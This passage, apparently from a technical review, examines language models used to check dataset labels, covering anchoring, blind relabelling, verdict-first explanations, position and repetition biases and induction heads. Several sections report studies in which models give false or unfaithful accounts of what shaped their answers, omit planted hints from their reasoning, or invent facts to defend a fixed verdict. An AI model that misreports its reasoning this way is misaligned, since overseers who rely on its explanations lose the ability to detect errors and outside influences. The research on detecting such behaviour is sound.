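Both additions also changed the results when the checker saw no label. With the label hidden, the warning raised the number of Llama's errors that GPT-4.1 corrected from 48 to 66, perhaps because the instruction to judge only by the criteria made it read them more carefully. Hiding the label and asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the best total for the whole set of messages, 231 of 441, compared with 229 for hiding the label and adding the warning.

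Neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning helped with scores. On one summary, including the block with the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 points under the normal prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the new score, but the overall drop remained. A team that measured only whether higher earlier scores led to higher new ones would have wrongly concluded that the warning had solved the problem.

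Results from other experiments on anchoring are just as mixed. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), two groups found less anchoring in models that reason before answering, while Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no benefit from additional reasoning. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering reduced its effect on all five test items, but the effect increased in one model, and five items were too few for a significant result. A warning adds few tokens (about 6% in the scoring test), but anyone who relies on it needs to test it on their own model and task.

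### The case for showing the label

A classifier's label is evidence, so a checker that never sees it lacks a good clue if the classifier is right 95% of the time. A checker that rejects the label after seeing it may also have a stronger reason for doing so.

Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, built a method on this idea, which they call Label-in-a-Haystack. It is meant for tasks such as recognising emotions in tweets, where several labels can be reasonable and a model's disagreement with a human label is often just a difference of opinion. The method has three steps:

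1. Put the tweet and the label under review at the start of the prompt, as if they were a worked example, and follow them with other worked examples.
2. Repeat the tweet at the end without a label, and ask the model to label its emotions.
3. Compare the model's answer with the supplied label. If they match, keep the label. If they differ, treat the label as suspect and consider the model's answer as a replacement.

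The prompt includes the classifier's label but no question about whether it is right. The model tends to copy a label it is shown, which makes it less likely to reject one. It will probably accept any label it judges at all plausible, even if it would have chosen a different one without seeing the classifier's.

The researchers had 11 colleagues judge labels from a standard set of tweets without knowing how the models had responded. The colleagues found the label unreasonable in 26 of the 30 cases where GPT-4 had failed to copy it, and in 5 of the 30 where GPT-4 had copied it. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 31 of 52 and 20 of 80. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, failure to copy was not a reliable sign of a bad label.

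They also tested a more obvious approach, much closer to ordinary label checking, in which the model sees a tweet with its label and says whether the label is reasonable. The colleagues agreed with 51 of 100 rejections by GPT-4o mini, compared with 31 of 52 when it failed to copy. They found only 10 of 100 accepted labels unreasonable, compared with 20 of 80 for copying. The direct question seems to catch more bad labels but also lead to more false rejections, although these samples are small.

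Label-in-a-Haystack misses many unreasonable labels. GPT-4o mini copied all but about 5% of the original labels. Together with the colleagues' judgments, this suggests that the method caught roughly one in ten of the labels they would have called unreasonable. That may be acceptable if false rejections are a serious problem, but the method is a poor way to clean a dataset thoroughly.

The method also requires a model that will disagree with a wrong label. Chochlakis and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones to test whether models would still copy them. The larger models copied far fewer of the random labels, and their answers were usually closer to the original label than to the random one. The smaller models copied many of the random labels too, so a copied label was only weak evidence that the label was right. GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o mini, which the researchers took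 as a sign that newer models had become more compliant with the user. If that trend continued, the method would become less useful as models improved in other ways.

Corrected labels were of little use for training. When the researchers trained and tested a small classifier on tweets with corrected labels, F1 rose from 0.689 to 0.692. When they corrected only the training labels and tested on the original ones, F1 fell to 0.680. The small gain may therefore have come from the corrected test labels being easier to predict.

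*AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of tutoring transcripts, reports a much larger benefit from showing the checker the label. GPT, Claude and Gemini models sorted tutors' remarks into 11 types, such as hints and praise, and then a model reviewed each label and kept or revised it. The researchers measured agreement with human-adjudicated labels by kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Average kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.64 when a model reviewed its own labels and to 0.44 when it reviewed another model's. Some pairs of models made the labels worse.

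But the study had no condition in which a model labelled the remarks a second time without seeing the first label. The improvement may have come from going through the definitions again, and a second attempt with the label hidden might have helped as much or more. The study does show that a model can still make useful corrections when it sees the first label.

A checker can also err in the opposite direction, by approving nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models reviewed feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. By the break-even rule, a checker that rejected 25% of wrong labels and 4% of right ones would improve accuracy only if more than about 14% of the labels were wrong. Anchoring could produce this pattern, but so could an inability to spot the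 mistakes. Only a comparison with checkers that can't see the outputs or labels could separate the two.

### Relabelling without the label

In blind relabelling, the model labels the text without being given the classifier's label, and a program compares the two labels. The model therefore cannot anchor on the classifier's label. It also cannot produce a reply like "1 = 1 is False", because the program does the comparison.

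Blind relabelling is useful only with some further way of deciding which disagreements to act on. If a program adopts the model's label wherever the two disagree, the final labels are all the model's own and the classifier contributes nothing. On the compliance messages, this would have reduced the number of correct labels from 219 to 215.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used language models' confidence to help check dataset labels. They took four datasets whose labels state whether one text is factually consistent with another, and had four models relabel a sample with four differently worded prompts. They averaged the probabilities the models gave each label, then took the more probable label as the answer and its average probability as the confidence. Two of the researchers reviewed the examples where this answer differed from the original label,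 without seeing either label.

The models disagreed with between 17.5% and 39.4% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. According to the researchers' figures, a little under half of these disagreements were real label errors, so flipping every disputed label would have made the datasets slightly worse. When the models were more than 95% confident in the other label, more than two-thirds of the disagreements were real errors, so flipping only those labels would have improved the datasets. People assigned the original labels, and a classifier's errors may be harder or easier to find.

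A confidence threshold and a visible label both make the model reject only the labels it judges clearly wrong. A user can set the threshold and see its effect on precision, whereas nobody controls how the strength of anchoring varies between models and prompts. However, Chochlakis and colleagues found that showing the label had some benefit that blind relabelling did not. When GPT-4 was shown a label and failed to copy it, the researchers' colleagues preferred its alternative to the original in 41 of 56 cases. They preferred its predictions made without the label in only 28 of 60. Applying a confidence threshold to those predictions might have closed much of the gap, but the comparison did not include one.

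Hiding the label does not make the model's errors independent of the classifier's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. All four judged the same texts against the same written criteria, and the language models never saw Jev's answers. On the errors that Jev made with the most confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies made those errors too. Some of these apparent errors may be cases where the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, but a checker would fail to flag the labels either way.

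The compliance data show the same overlap. Without seeing Llama's label, GPT-4.1 got 174 of the 222 mislabelled messages wrong, and it chose the same wrong label as Llama for 146 of them. Anchoring therefore did not cause most of the errors that GPT-4.1 failed to correct, and hiding the label could not have helped with them.

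## Explanations written to fit a verdict already given

A label checker that has to answer "True" or "False" before giving a reason will usually give a reason that supports that answer, whatever led to it. This explains how a wrong verdict can come with a confident, false reason, but not why the verdict was wrong.

### How one word shapes the rest of the reply

Let v be the verdict and e the explanation. The probability of a reply that opens with the verdict splits into two factors:

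P(v, e | prompt) = P(v | prompt) × P(e | prompt, v).

The model writes its verdict before any reasoning and can't delete it afterwards. Suppose a post is correctly labelled and the model has a 5% probability of answering "False". In about 95 of 100 runs, the reply opens with "True" and probably continues with a sound reason. In the other 5, the model argues that the correct label is wrong, and nothing in the reply shows that this verdict was unlikely.

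Take the post "Finally got my social anxiety diagnosis last spring", this time with the correct label, 1. A bad reply might develop like this:

1. The model writes "False". Earlier replies in the context may have begun that way, or the program may have picked an unlikely token by chance.
2. It continues with "because the user", which would be just as likely after "True".
3. After "True", the likeliest next words would be "reports a diagnosis". After "False", those words would contradict the verdict, so "does not" and "only mentions" become more likely.
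4. It writes "does not say that a doctor made the diagnosis". This is accurate, but the labelling rules don't require a doctor.
5. With "False" and a missing doctor in the context, "so the label should be 0" is almost certain to follow.

The model rejected the label first and then had to supply an objection. If nothing in the post justifies an objection, the model can only write an irrelevant one, an invented one or nonsense such as "1 = 1 is False".

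Earlier posts and verdicts can carry over into a new verdict just by changing the probability of a single token. The model then writes an explanation about the post under review, and a reader can't tell from it that anything else affected the verdict.

A model can still retract its opening word. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had four small open models pick the better of two answers. The prompt asked for a single character, but the models could keep writing. Qwen3-4B went on to argue for the opposite verdict in 15 of 271 replies, Phi-3.5-mini in 14 of 257, Qwen3-8B in 8 of 285 and Llama-3.1-8B in none of 300. A program that stores only the first word would record verdicts the model later withdrew. In most of the replies the first verdict presumably needed no correction, so these figures don't show how often a model corrects a wrong first word.

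Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, used a task in which a model, LLaDA-8B, checks real-world claims against supplied evidence. Devasier fixed the wrong verdict in the reply and had the model fill in the justification. The model defended the wrong verdict in 56% of cases, mostly through bad logic (37%) or facts that were not in the evidence (13%). One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but contained no dates, and LLaDA justified the verdict "refuted" by stating that the real date was September 26.

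In the other 44%, the justification contradicted the fixed verdict and supported the right answer, so a verdict strongly influences the justification but often fails to determine it. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which can fill in a reply's words in any order, so the rate for ordinary models may differ.

### Claims a model rejects when asked separately

A false explanation might only show that the model doesn't know any better. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this by asking models about their own false claims in a new session. They wrote 500 yes/no questions of each of three kinds, chosen so that a wrong answer would need a false claim that is easy to check:

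- Is a given number prime? The answer was always yes, so a model that answered no had to invent factors.
- Did any US senator from a given state attend a given college? The answer was always no, so a model that answered yes had to name someone who didn't fit.
- Do any of 12 listed flights connect two given cities, directly or with changes? The answer was always no, so a model that answered yes had to invent a flight.

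ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 gave "Yes" or "No" as the first token more than 95% of the time. These answers were often wrong, and the models added a justification to every wrong one. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9791 is 13 × 751, but when asked in a new session whether 9791 is divisible by 13, it answered no.

| Questions (500 each) | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: claim later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: claim later rejected |
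|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 | 125 | 374 | 346 |
| Senators | 153 | 98 | 435 | 323 |
| Flights | 410 | 396 | 442 | 417 |

Across the three kinds of question, ChatGPT rejected its own claim after 69% of its wrong answers and GPT-4 after 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, where an early mistake leads the model to make others it would otherwise avoid. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes it to the false premise in the context, which strengthens the model's association with the false outcome. ChatGPT's answers about primes are an exception. It stood by most of its false factors, so ignorance may be enough to explain those errors.

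The correct answer to the question that exposed a false claim was always "No", and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models rejected true claims. A general tendency to answer "No" could therefore have inflated the results. It can't fully explain them, though, because the same models had wrongly answered "Yes" about flights and senators.

Zhang and colleagues also chose questions that a model can't reliably answer in one step, which is why the error rates are so high. Deciding whether a post reports a diagnosis is usually much easier. Their results therefore help predict what a checker writes after a wrong verdict, but they are a poor guide to how often it gives one.

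### Worked examples whose answer was always (A)

In the snowballing experiment, the false claims followed from the model's own first word. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether worked examples earlier in the prompt could also influence the model. They used multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests. In the worked examples, they reordered the options so that the right answer was always (A). The model then reasoned about a new question before answering it. If it had picked up the pattern, it should choose (A) too often, even when (A) was wrong.

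Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), and the models wrote plausible but misleading arguments for their wrong answers. Turpin and colleagues also tested other kinds of bias, such as attributing an answer to an authority, and 36% was the largest fall they found, so the always-(A) examples may have lowered accuracy by less. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the explanations did not mention the features that had swayed the answers.

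Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An explanation can be true without being faithful. For example, a checker might accept a correct label only because its last ten replies began with "True", and then explain the verdict by quoting the post accurately. That explanation would be unfaithful because the quoted text played no part in the verdict.

The always-(A) experiment is the early result closest to what Jiang and colleagues suspected about the COVID labels. A pattern in solved items changed the model's answer to a new item, but the explanation cited only the new item's content. Someone reading the explanations one by one would not have noticed the pattern. Turpin and colleagues could detect its effect because they had put the pattern there and could compare results with and without it.

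Young tried a related manipulation on 12 recent open reasoning models, moving a chosen wrong option into position (A). The models switched to that option in only 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3%. The prompts had no worked examples, so there was no pattern to copy. The result suggests that these models have little preference for the first option, but it doesn't show whether the 2023 examples would sway them.

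### What reasoning models leave out

Young tested whether the long thinking that reasoning models write before answering reveals what influenced the answer. The test added a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models changed their answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the thinking acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

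Models least often acknowledged the hint that most resembles an earlier verdict. The hint was worded "In a previous conversation, you answered this exact question and selected [the wrong option]." Models acknowledged it for only 35.5% of the 650 answers that followed it, compared with 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key. If earlier verdicts in a conversation work in a similar way, a checker would often not mention them in its thinking.

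The exact rates are not very reliable. Classifying the same replies a different way changed Young's figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young reported 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025 (and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Young used blunter hints and a looser criterion for counting a reply as acknowledging them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against this approach because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A model may also mention a hint while checking its answer at the end, even if the hint had no influence, so counting mentions can mislead in both directions. Still, someone running a label checker can't find an influence by reading text that doesn't mention it.

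Most people who use a checker store only the short reason in its final answer, which is much less informative than the thinking. A rough keyword count by Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found no acknowledgement in either text in 11.8% of cases. Storing the thinking is therefore worthwhile where the provider makes it available, but thinking that shows no sign of an outside influence doesn't rule one out.

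Asking the model afterwards is even less reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into the thinking of three reasoning models before they wrote a list. For a list of five great scientists, for example, the sentence was a resolution to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists when no sentence was inserted. With the insertion, it appeared in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists, 14% of Qwen3-8B's and 7% of Qwen3-235B's.

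Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. When the planted reason was plausible, DeepSeek-R1 gave it 35% of the time, Qwen3-8B 14% and Qwen3-235B 71%. Otherwise the models typically gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. When the planted reason was an outburst of hatred for humans, disclosure fell to between 1% and 18%, perhaps because training discourages models from repeating such things. The plausible reasons are a better guide to label checking, and even with those, two of the three models usually gave a false account.

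Planted hints and sentences are artificial, but *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* also summarises work on realistic prompts, where commercial models rationalised after the fact at rates of 7% to 13%.

### What reasoning before the verdict repairs

If the checker gives its reasons first, the factors change places:

P(e, v | prompt) = P(e | prompt) × P(v | prompt, e).

A model that reasons before giving a verdict can use the reasoning to reach that verdict, rather than to justify one it has already written. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, ChatGPT's wrong answers fell from 902 to 141 out of 1,500, and GPT-4's from 1,251 to 58. Most of the remaining errors still involved snowballing, in which a false step early in the reasoning led to further claims that the model rejected when asked about them separately. This happened in 123 of ChatGPT's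 141 errors and 55 of GPT-4's 58.

The gains are smaller on tasks that resemble label checking. In Devasier's fact-checking test, Llama 3.1 8B got 69.7% of claims right when it gave the verdict first and 72.5% when it gave the justification first. Qwen3-8B got 89.5% with the verdict first and 88.0% with the justification first, but thinking was on in both conditions, so it always reasoned before the verdict. With 500 claims and one run each, neither difference is strong evidence. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most models judged less consistently when told to skip the reasoning. On the harder comparisons, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, got much worse, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed about the same or improved.

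Forcing an immediate verdict does the most harm when the model would otherwise have reasoned first. Villuri and colleagues told Qwen3 models to answer with one character, but on hard technical comparisons the models often began with something other than a verdict. For 924 pairs of answers where this happened, the researchers forced a verdict by taking whichever verdict token had the higher probability at the first position. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the forced verdict on 829 pairs (90%), nearly always because the model had picked whichever answer came first. When the model was allowed to write before giving its verdict, swapping the order changed the verdict on 439 pairs (48%).

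A forced verdict on such an item depends almost entirely on the prompt's layout. A label checker could have the same problem if software forces the model to begin its output with "True" or "False". Writing before answering removed much of the position bias on these pairs, but the models were still close to chance at finding the better answer.

Putting the reasoning before the verdict also doesn't ensure that the model is undecided when it starts. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) examined the internal activity of five small models at the last token before the reasoning began. They trained a probe, a simple formula, to predict the final yes or no from that activity. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

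The probe scored at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and on judging whether behaviour was socially acceptable, so it could nearly always predict the answer before the model wrote any reasoning. On logical deduction it scored between 0.69 and 0.88. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on that task, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the causal role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

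Cox and colleagues then pushed each model's internal activity towards the opposite answer while it wrote. Many answers flipped, and some models invented premises to support the new answer. After one such push, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In a test on a reasoning model, the same kind of push rarely changed the answer, so the finding may not extend to the models that people would now choose as checkers.

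Deciding whether a post reports a diagnosis is probably more like spotting an anachronism than solving a logic puzzle. If so, a small checker's verdict may be fixed before it starts to reason, and the reasoning may serve to justify that verdict even though it is written first.

Bad reasoning can also lead to a bad verdict. When Devasier gave LLaDA the faulty justifications it had written for wrong verdicts and had it choose the verdict again, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it was given justifications written by people. A checker that reasons before choosing a verdict still has all the earlier posts and labels in its context, and they can influence its reasoning as easily as its verdict. Step-by-step reasoning did not stop the attached label from swaying GPT-4.1.

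Another option is to generate the verdict and the explanation separately. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, had a model write a short reasoning sequence, then asked for the answer and the explanation in separate requests. Each request included the reasoning but not the other reply, so neither reply could be written to fit the other. They trained models to imitate simple classifiers whose steps were known, and measured how often the answer and the explanation gave the same class. On one task, agreement rose from 63% without the shared reasoning to 96.5% with it for Llama 3 8B, and from 47% to 99.5% for Phi-4.

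A checker's explanation can agree with its verdict and still be unfaithful, because both could contain the same mistake from the reasoning. If the checker writes its explanation separately and it supports a different label from the verdict, at least one of them is wrong. This disagreement is a useful warning, but it will seldom appear when the checker writes its explanation after its verdict.

### Explanations as a sign of a wrong label

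An explanation that misreports what caused the verdict may still help to predict whether the label is right. A model can easily write a short, specific reason for a verdict that the text supports, but it has to give a vaguer one if the text doesn't support the verdict, and this difference may be visible in the wording.

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, the study of classroom talk mentioned earlier, found such differences. Its 30,300 labels and reasons came from GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The classifier that used only the reasons to judge whether labels were correct had an F1 of 0.83. Compared with reasons for correct labels, reasons for wrong labels were usually longer and contained more words such as "might" and "could" and fewer such as "because".

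The F1 could refer to finding correct labels or wrong ones, since the paper describes the result both ways. The published scores imply that roughly half of the labels in the test were wrong and that the classifier caught about 76% or 85% of them, depending on the reading. If only 5% of the labels had been wrong and the classifier had worked equally well, roughly one warning in five or six would have been correct.

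Some of the classifier's success may come from recognising labels, because a reason usually reveals which label it supports, and some labels are wrong more often than others. Performance was much weaker within some labels. For remarks labelled as getting students to relate to each other's ideas, F1 was 0.15, and training a classifier only on that label raised it to 0.46. How easily errors could be detected also depended on the model that wrote the reasons, with errors by GPT-5 and o3 the easiest and errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet the hardest. Anyone using this method would need to train on a sample of their own checker's verdicts, with the correct answers.

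Careful human readers can also tell good verdicts from bad ones. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, asked models to say whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and then to explain their answer. Three annotators then judged the explanations. The table covers GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 texts by people and 100 by language models.

| GPT-4o's verdict | Sound explanation | Faulty explanation |
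|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92 | 50 |
| Wrong | 10 | 48 |

Nearly half of the verdicts with a faulty explanation were wrong, compared with a tenth of those with a sound one. But 50 of the 142 correct verdicts had a faulty explanation, so a faulty explanation justifies rechecking a verdict but not overturning it. The annotators also co-wrote the paper, and may have judged an explanation more harshly if they knew the verdict was wrong.

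Hallucinations were uncommon among the faulty explanations for wrong verdicts. Ji and colleagues put them at 10.9% for GPT-4o, 18.9% for Llama-3.3-70B and 9.9% for Qwen2-72B. Most of the other faulty explanations relied on weak evidence, as when a model treated grammatical mistakes as a sign of machine writing. A program that only checks whether the quoted words appear in the text would miss this kind of error. Adding "Undecided" as a third answer improved both verdicts and explanations, but the annotators also moved some texts into that category, so the scores with and without it don't measure quite the same task.

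Casual readers are less likely to notice a bad explanation. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 people, who preferred explanations written by language models to ones built from fixed rules. The researchers also found that some wrong predictions came with intuitive explanations, and they name over-reliance as the main risk.

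Instead of relying on a person or a trained classifier, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had language models assess their own explanations. They used 500 pairs of sentences. The label for each pair states whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and more than one label can be reasonable. EVADE works in three steps:

1. For each possible label, a model writes every distinct explanation it can find, or declines if the label makes no sense.
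2. The model scores each explanation from 0 to 1 for how well it supports its label.
3. If all the explanations for a label score below a threshold, EVADE treats the label as an error.

Human annotators gave reasons for an average of 1.76 of the three labels per pair. Although the prompt allowed the models to decline, three of the four gave reasons for all three labels on essentially every pair, and the fourth averaged 2.87. The fact that a model gave reasons for a label was therefore almost no evidence that the label was reasonable.

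The scores were more useful when the model could compare explanations. Llama-3.3-70B scored its explanations 0.85 on average when it saw them one at a time, and 0.65 when it saw all its explanations for a pair together. The other three models also gave lower scores when they saw the explanations together. A checker that writes only a defence of its own verdict doesn't compare explanations this way.

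Even so, EVADE was not very good at finding errors. Zuo and colleagues used the scores to rank the human labels by how suspicious they were, and compared the ranking with the labels the annotators had withdrawn on a second look. In the best setup, where Llama-3.3-70B scored explanations by all four models, 31 of the 100 most suspicious labels were real errors, or 24% of all the errors. A random ranking would have found about 15. The two smallest models did little better than that, and sometimes worse.

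Removing the suspicious labels had mixed effects on training. A small classifier trained on the original human labels had an F1 of 0.625. Removing the labels the best setup rejected raised its F1 to 0.676, while removing the ones the annotators had withdrawn lowered it to 0.613. However, removing the labels EVADE rejected made the classifier slightly worse at predicting how a group of 100 people would divide among the three labels. Some of the rejected labels were probably reasonable minority readings, which a model had explained adequately and then scored too low.

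## Repeated labels and wording among worked examples

Besides teaching the task, worked examples make the labels and phrases they contain more likely to appear in the next reply, whatever the new post says. In small models this effect can determine nearly every answer, but it seems to be weaker in larger ones. In the test closest to this case, a model acting as a judge accepted too much when most of the examples were acceptances, but didn't reject too much when most were rejections. A surplus of rejections among the examples is therefore a doubtful explanation for the rejected COVID labels, and copying the format of an earlier reply is a better one.

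### Frequent, recent and common labels

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the worked examples in its prompt and on their order. They tested versions with 2.7 to 175 billion parameters. On film reviews, the smallest version's accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of its four examples.

GPT-3 favoured whichever label was more frequent among the examples. If most were positive, it labelled most reviews positive, although half of the test reviews were negative. With a single example, it often repeated that example's label, so one example sometimes gave lower accuracy than none. On factual questions with four worked examples, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers also repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although only 24.7% should have.

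Position could outweigh frequency. After three positive examples and then one negative example, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative.

GPT-3 also favoured labels that are common words, a bias from its training, not from the examples. On texts spread evenly over 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". A label checker could favour "True" or "False" in the same way before it sees any examples.

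### Correcting for the bias with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues noticed that these biases mostly shift all of a model's probabilities in one direction. To measure the shift, they kept the worked examples and replaced the item with an empty input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then find every label equally likely. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, which leaves 38.2% for negative. The correction divides this bias out:

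score(label) = P(label | examples, item) / P(label | examples, empty input).

Suppose a real review gets 0.55 for positive and 0.45 for negative. The scores are

positive: 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89
negative: 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18

so the answer changes to negative. With two labels, the correction just moves the cut-off. If c is the probability of "positive" on the empty input and p is its probability on the review, then p/c is greater than (1 − p)/(1 − c) exactly when p is greater than c. The review now needs more than 0.618 to count as positive, not 0.5.

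With four worked examples, the correction raised the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest model's accuracy rose only slightly on film reviews, from 93.6% to 94.3%, but it rose from 61.0% to 85.9% on sorting news articles by topic.

The method doesn't transfer directly to a label checker, because an empty post has a correct verdict. Under the social anxiety rules, an empty post doesn't report a diagnosis, so the checker should accept label 0 and reject label 1. If it gives "True" a probability of 0.02 for an empty post with label 1, the correction multiplies the probability of "True" by 50 for every real post with that label, and the checker will accept almost all of them. Averaging the probabilities for an empty post with label 0 and one with label 1 might solve this, since one verdict should be "True" and the other "False", but it would need testing.

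The method has other limits. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it uses only the first token of a long label, so it can't separate two labels that begin with the same word. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the method becomes impractical if the examples change with every item, because each new set needs its own measurement. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't supply. And if a checker reasons before its verdict, the verdict's probability depends on the reasoning, so the method has no fixed bias to divide out.

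### Why repetition strengthens itself

Language models assign higher probability to text that has already appeared in their context. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated sentences up to 100 times in the context of a model with 750 million parameters. They compared, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. One earlier occurrence of a sentence made more than 90% of its tokens more likely. The probability kept rising with further repeats and eventually levelled off.

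Each time the model repeats a sentence, the context contains one more copy, which makes another repetition more likely. The effect was stronger for sentences that were already likely, and a model that always picks the most likely token writes such sentences. A checker's stock phrases, such as "because the user", probably belong to this group too.

Repetition can make a model more likely to reproduce a pattern even when only two tokens recur. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) first repeated "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, which raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. They then kept only two tokens of a sentence and replaced the rest with random ones at each repeat. The second token still became more likely after the first each time the pair recurred. Its probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repeats when the two were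 adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, regardless of the distance. The effect was stronger in larger models.

Yan and colleagues found a likely reason in Wikipedia, where a word becomes more likely to appear again the more often it has appeared in a passage. A model trained on such text learns to predict repetition in general, which is different from memorising particular duplicated texts. This tendency is also part of why worked examples are useful. After a few lines like "Answer: D", a model replies with a letter instead of starting a conversation.

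### Attention heads that copy

Part of the copying mechanism is known. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe heads that complete the pattern

A B … A → B.

Two heads in different layers do this together. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they work as follows:

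1. The head in the earlier layer adds to each token information about the token before it, so "sat" now carries the information that it followed "cat".
2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the head in the later layer finds the token that followed "cat" last time and makes "sat" more likely.

The same heads work on random tokens, so they follow a general rule rather than relying on memorised phrases. Olsson and colleagues argue that similar heads in large models also match approximately, predicting something like B after something like A. In a checking prompt, the word "Verdict:" before the new reply would match every earlier "Verdict:" and make whatever followed those more likely. Approximate matching would give extra weight to examples whose posts resemble the new one.

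Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced the models' ability to use context, but Olsson and colleagues had mostly correlational evidence for large models. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites later work suggesting that nearly all heads contribute something to copying. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) traces majority-label bias to attention as well, because a label with fewer examples receives less attention.

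### Worked examples with wrong labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 examples in which every label was wrong in a consistent way; for instance, every vegetable might be labelled "sport". On 14 ordinary classification datasets, the average accuracy of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, was 65.5% after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples gave to items of the same class, rather than just making random errors.

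To find where this happened, Halawi and colleagues applied the model's final output step to its internal state after each layer, which gives a provisional answer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar after correct and wrong examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and accuracy after wrong examples fell from there. Removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after wrong examples to 47.7% and lowered it by only 1.5 points after correct ones. The same change helped two other models much less, adding about 3 points in GPT-2 XL and 1 in GPT-NeoX.

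Removing only the late attention heads helped GPT-J about as much as removing the late layers. Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new one. Using only a toy dataset, they chose five, about 1% of all the heads. Removing these five closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and wrong examples on the 14 other datasets, with little loss after correct examples. Removing five random heads barely helped, so the chosen heads seem to cause some of the copying. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) later identified two more groups of heads involved in handling false examples.

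### Eight examples with the same label

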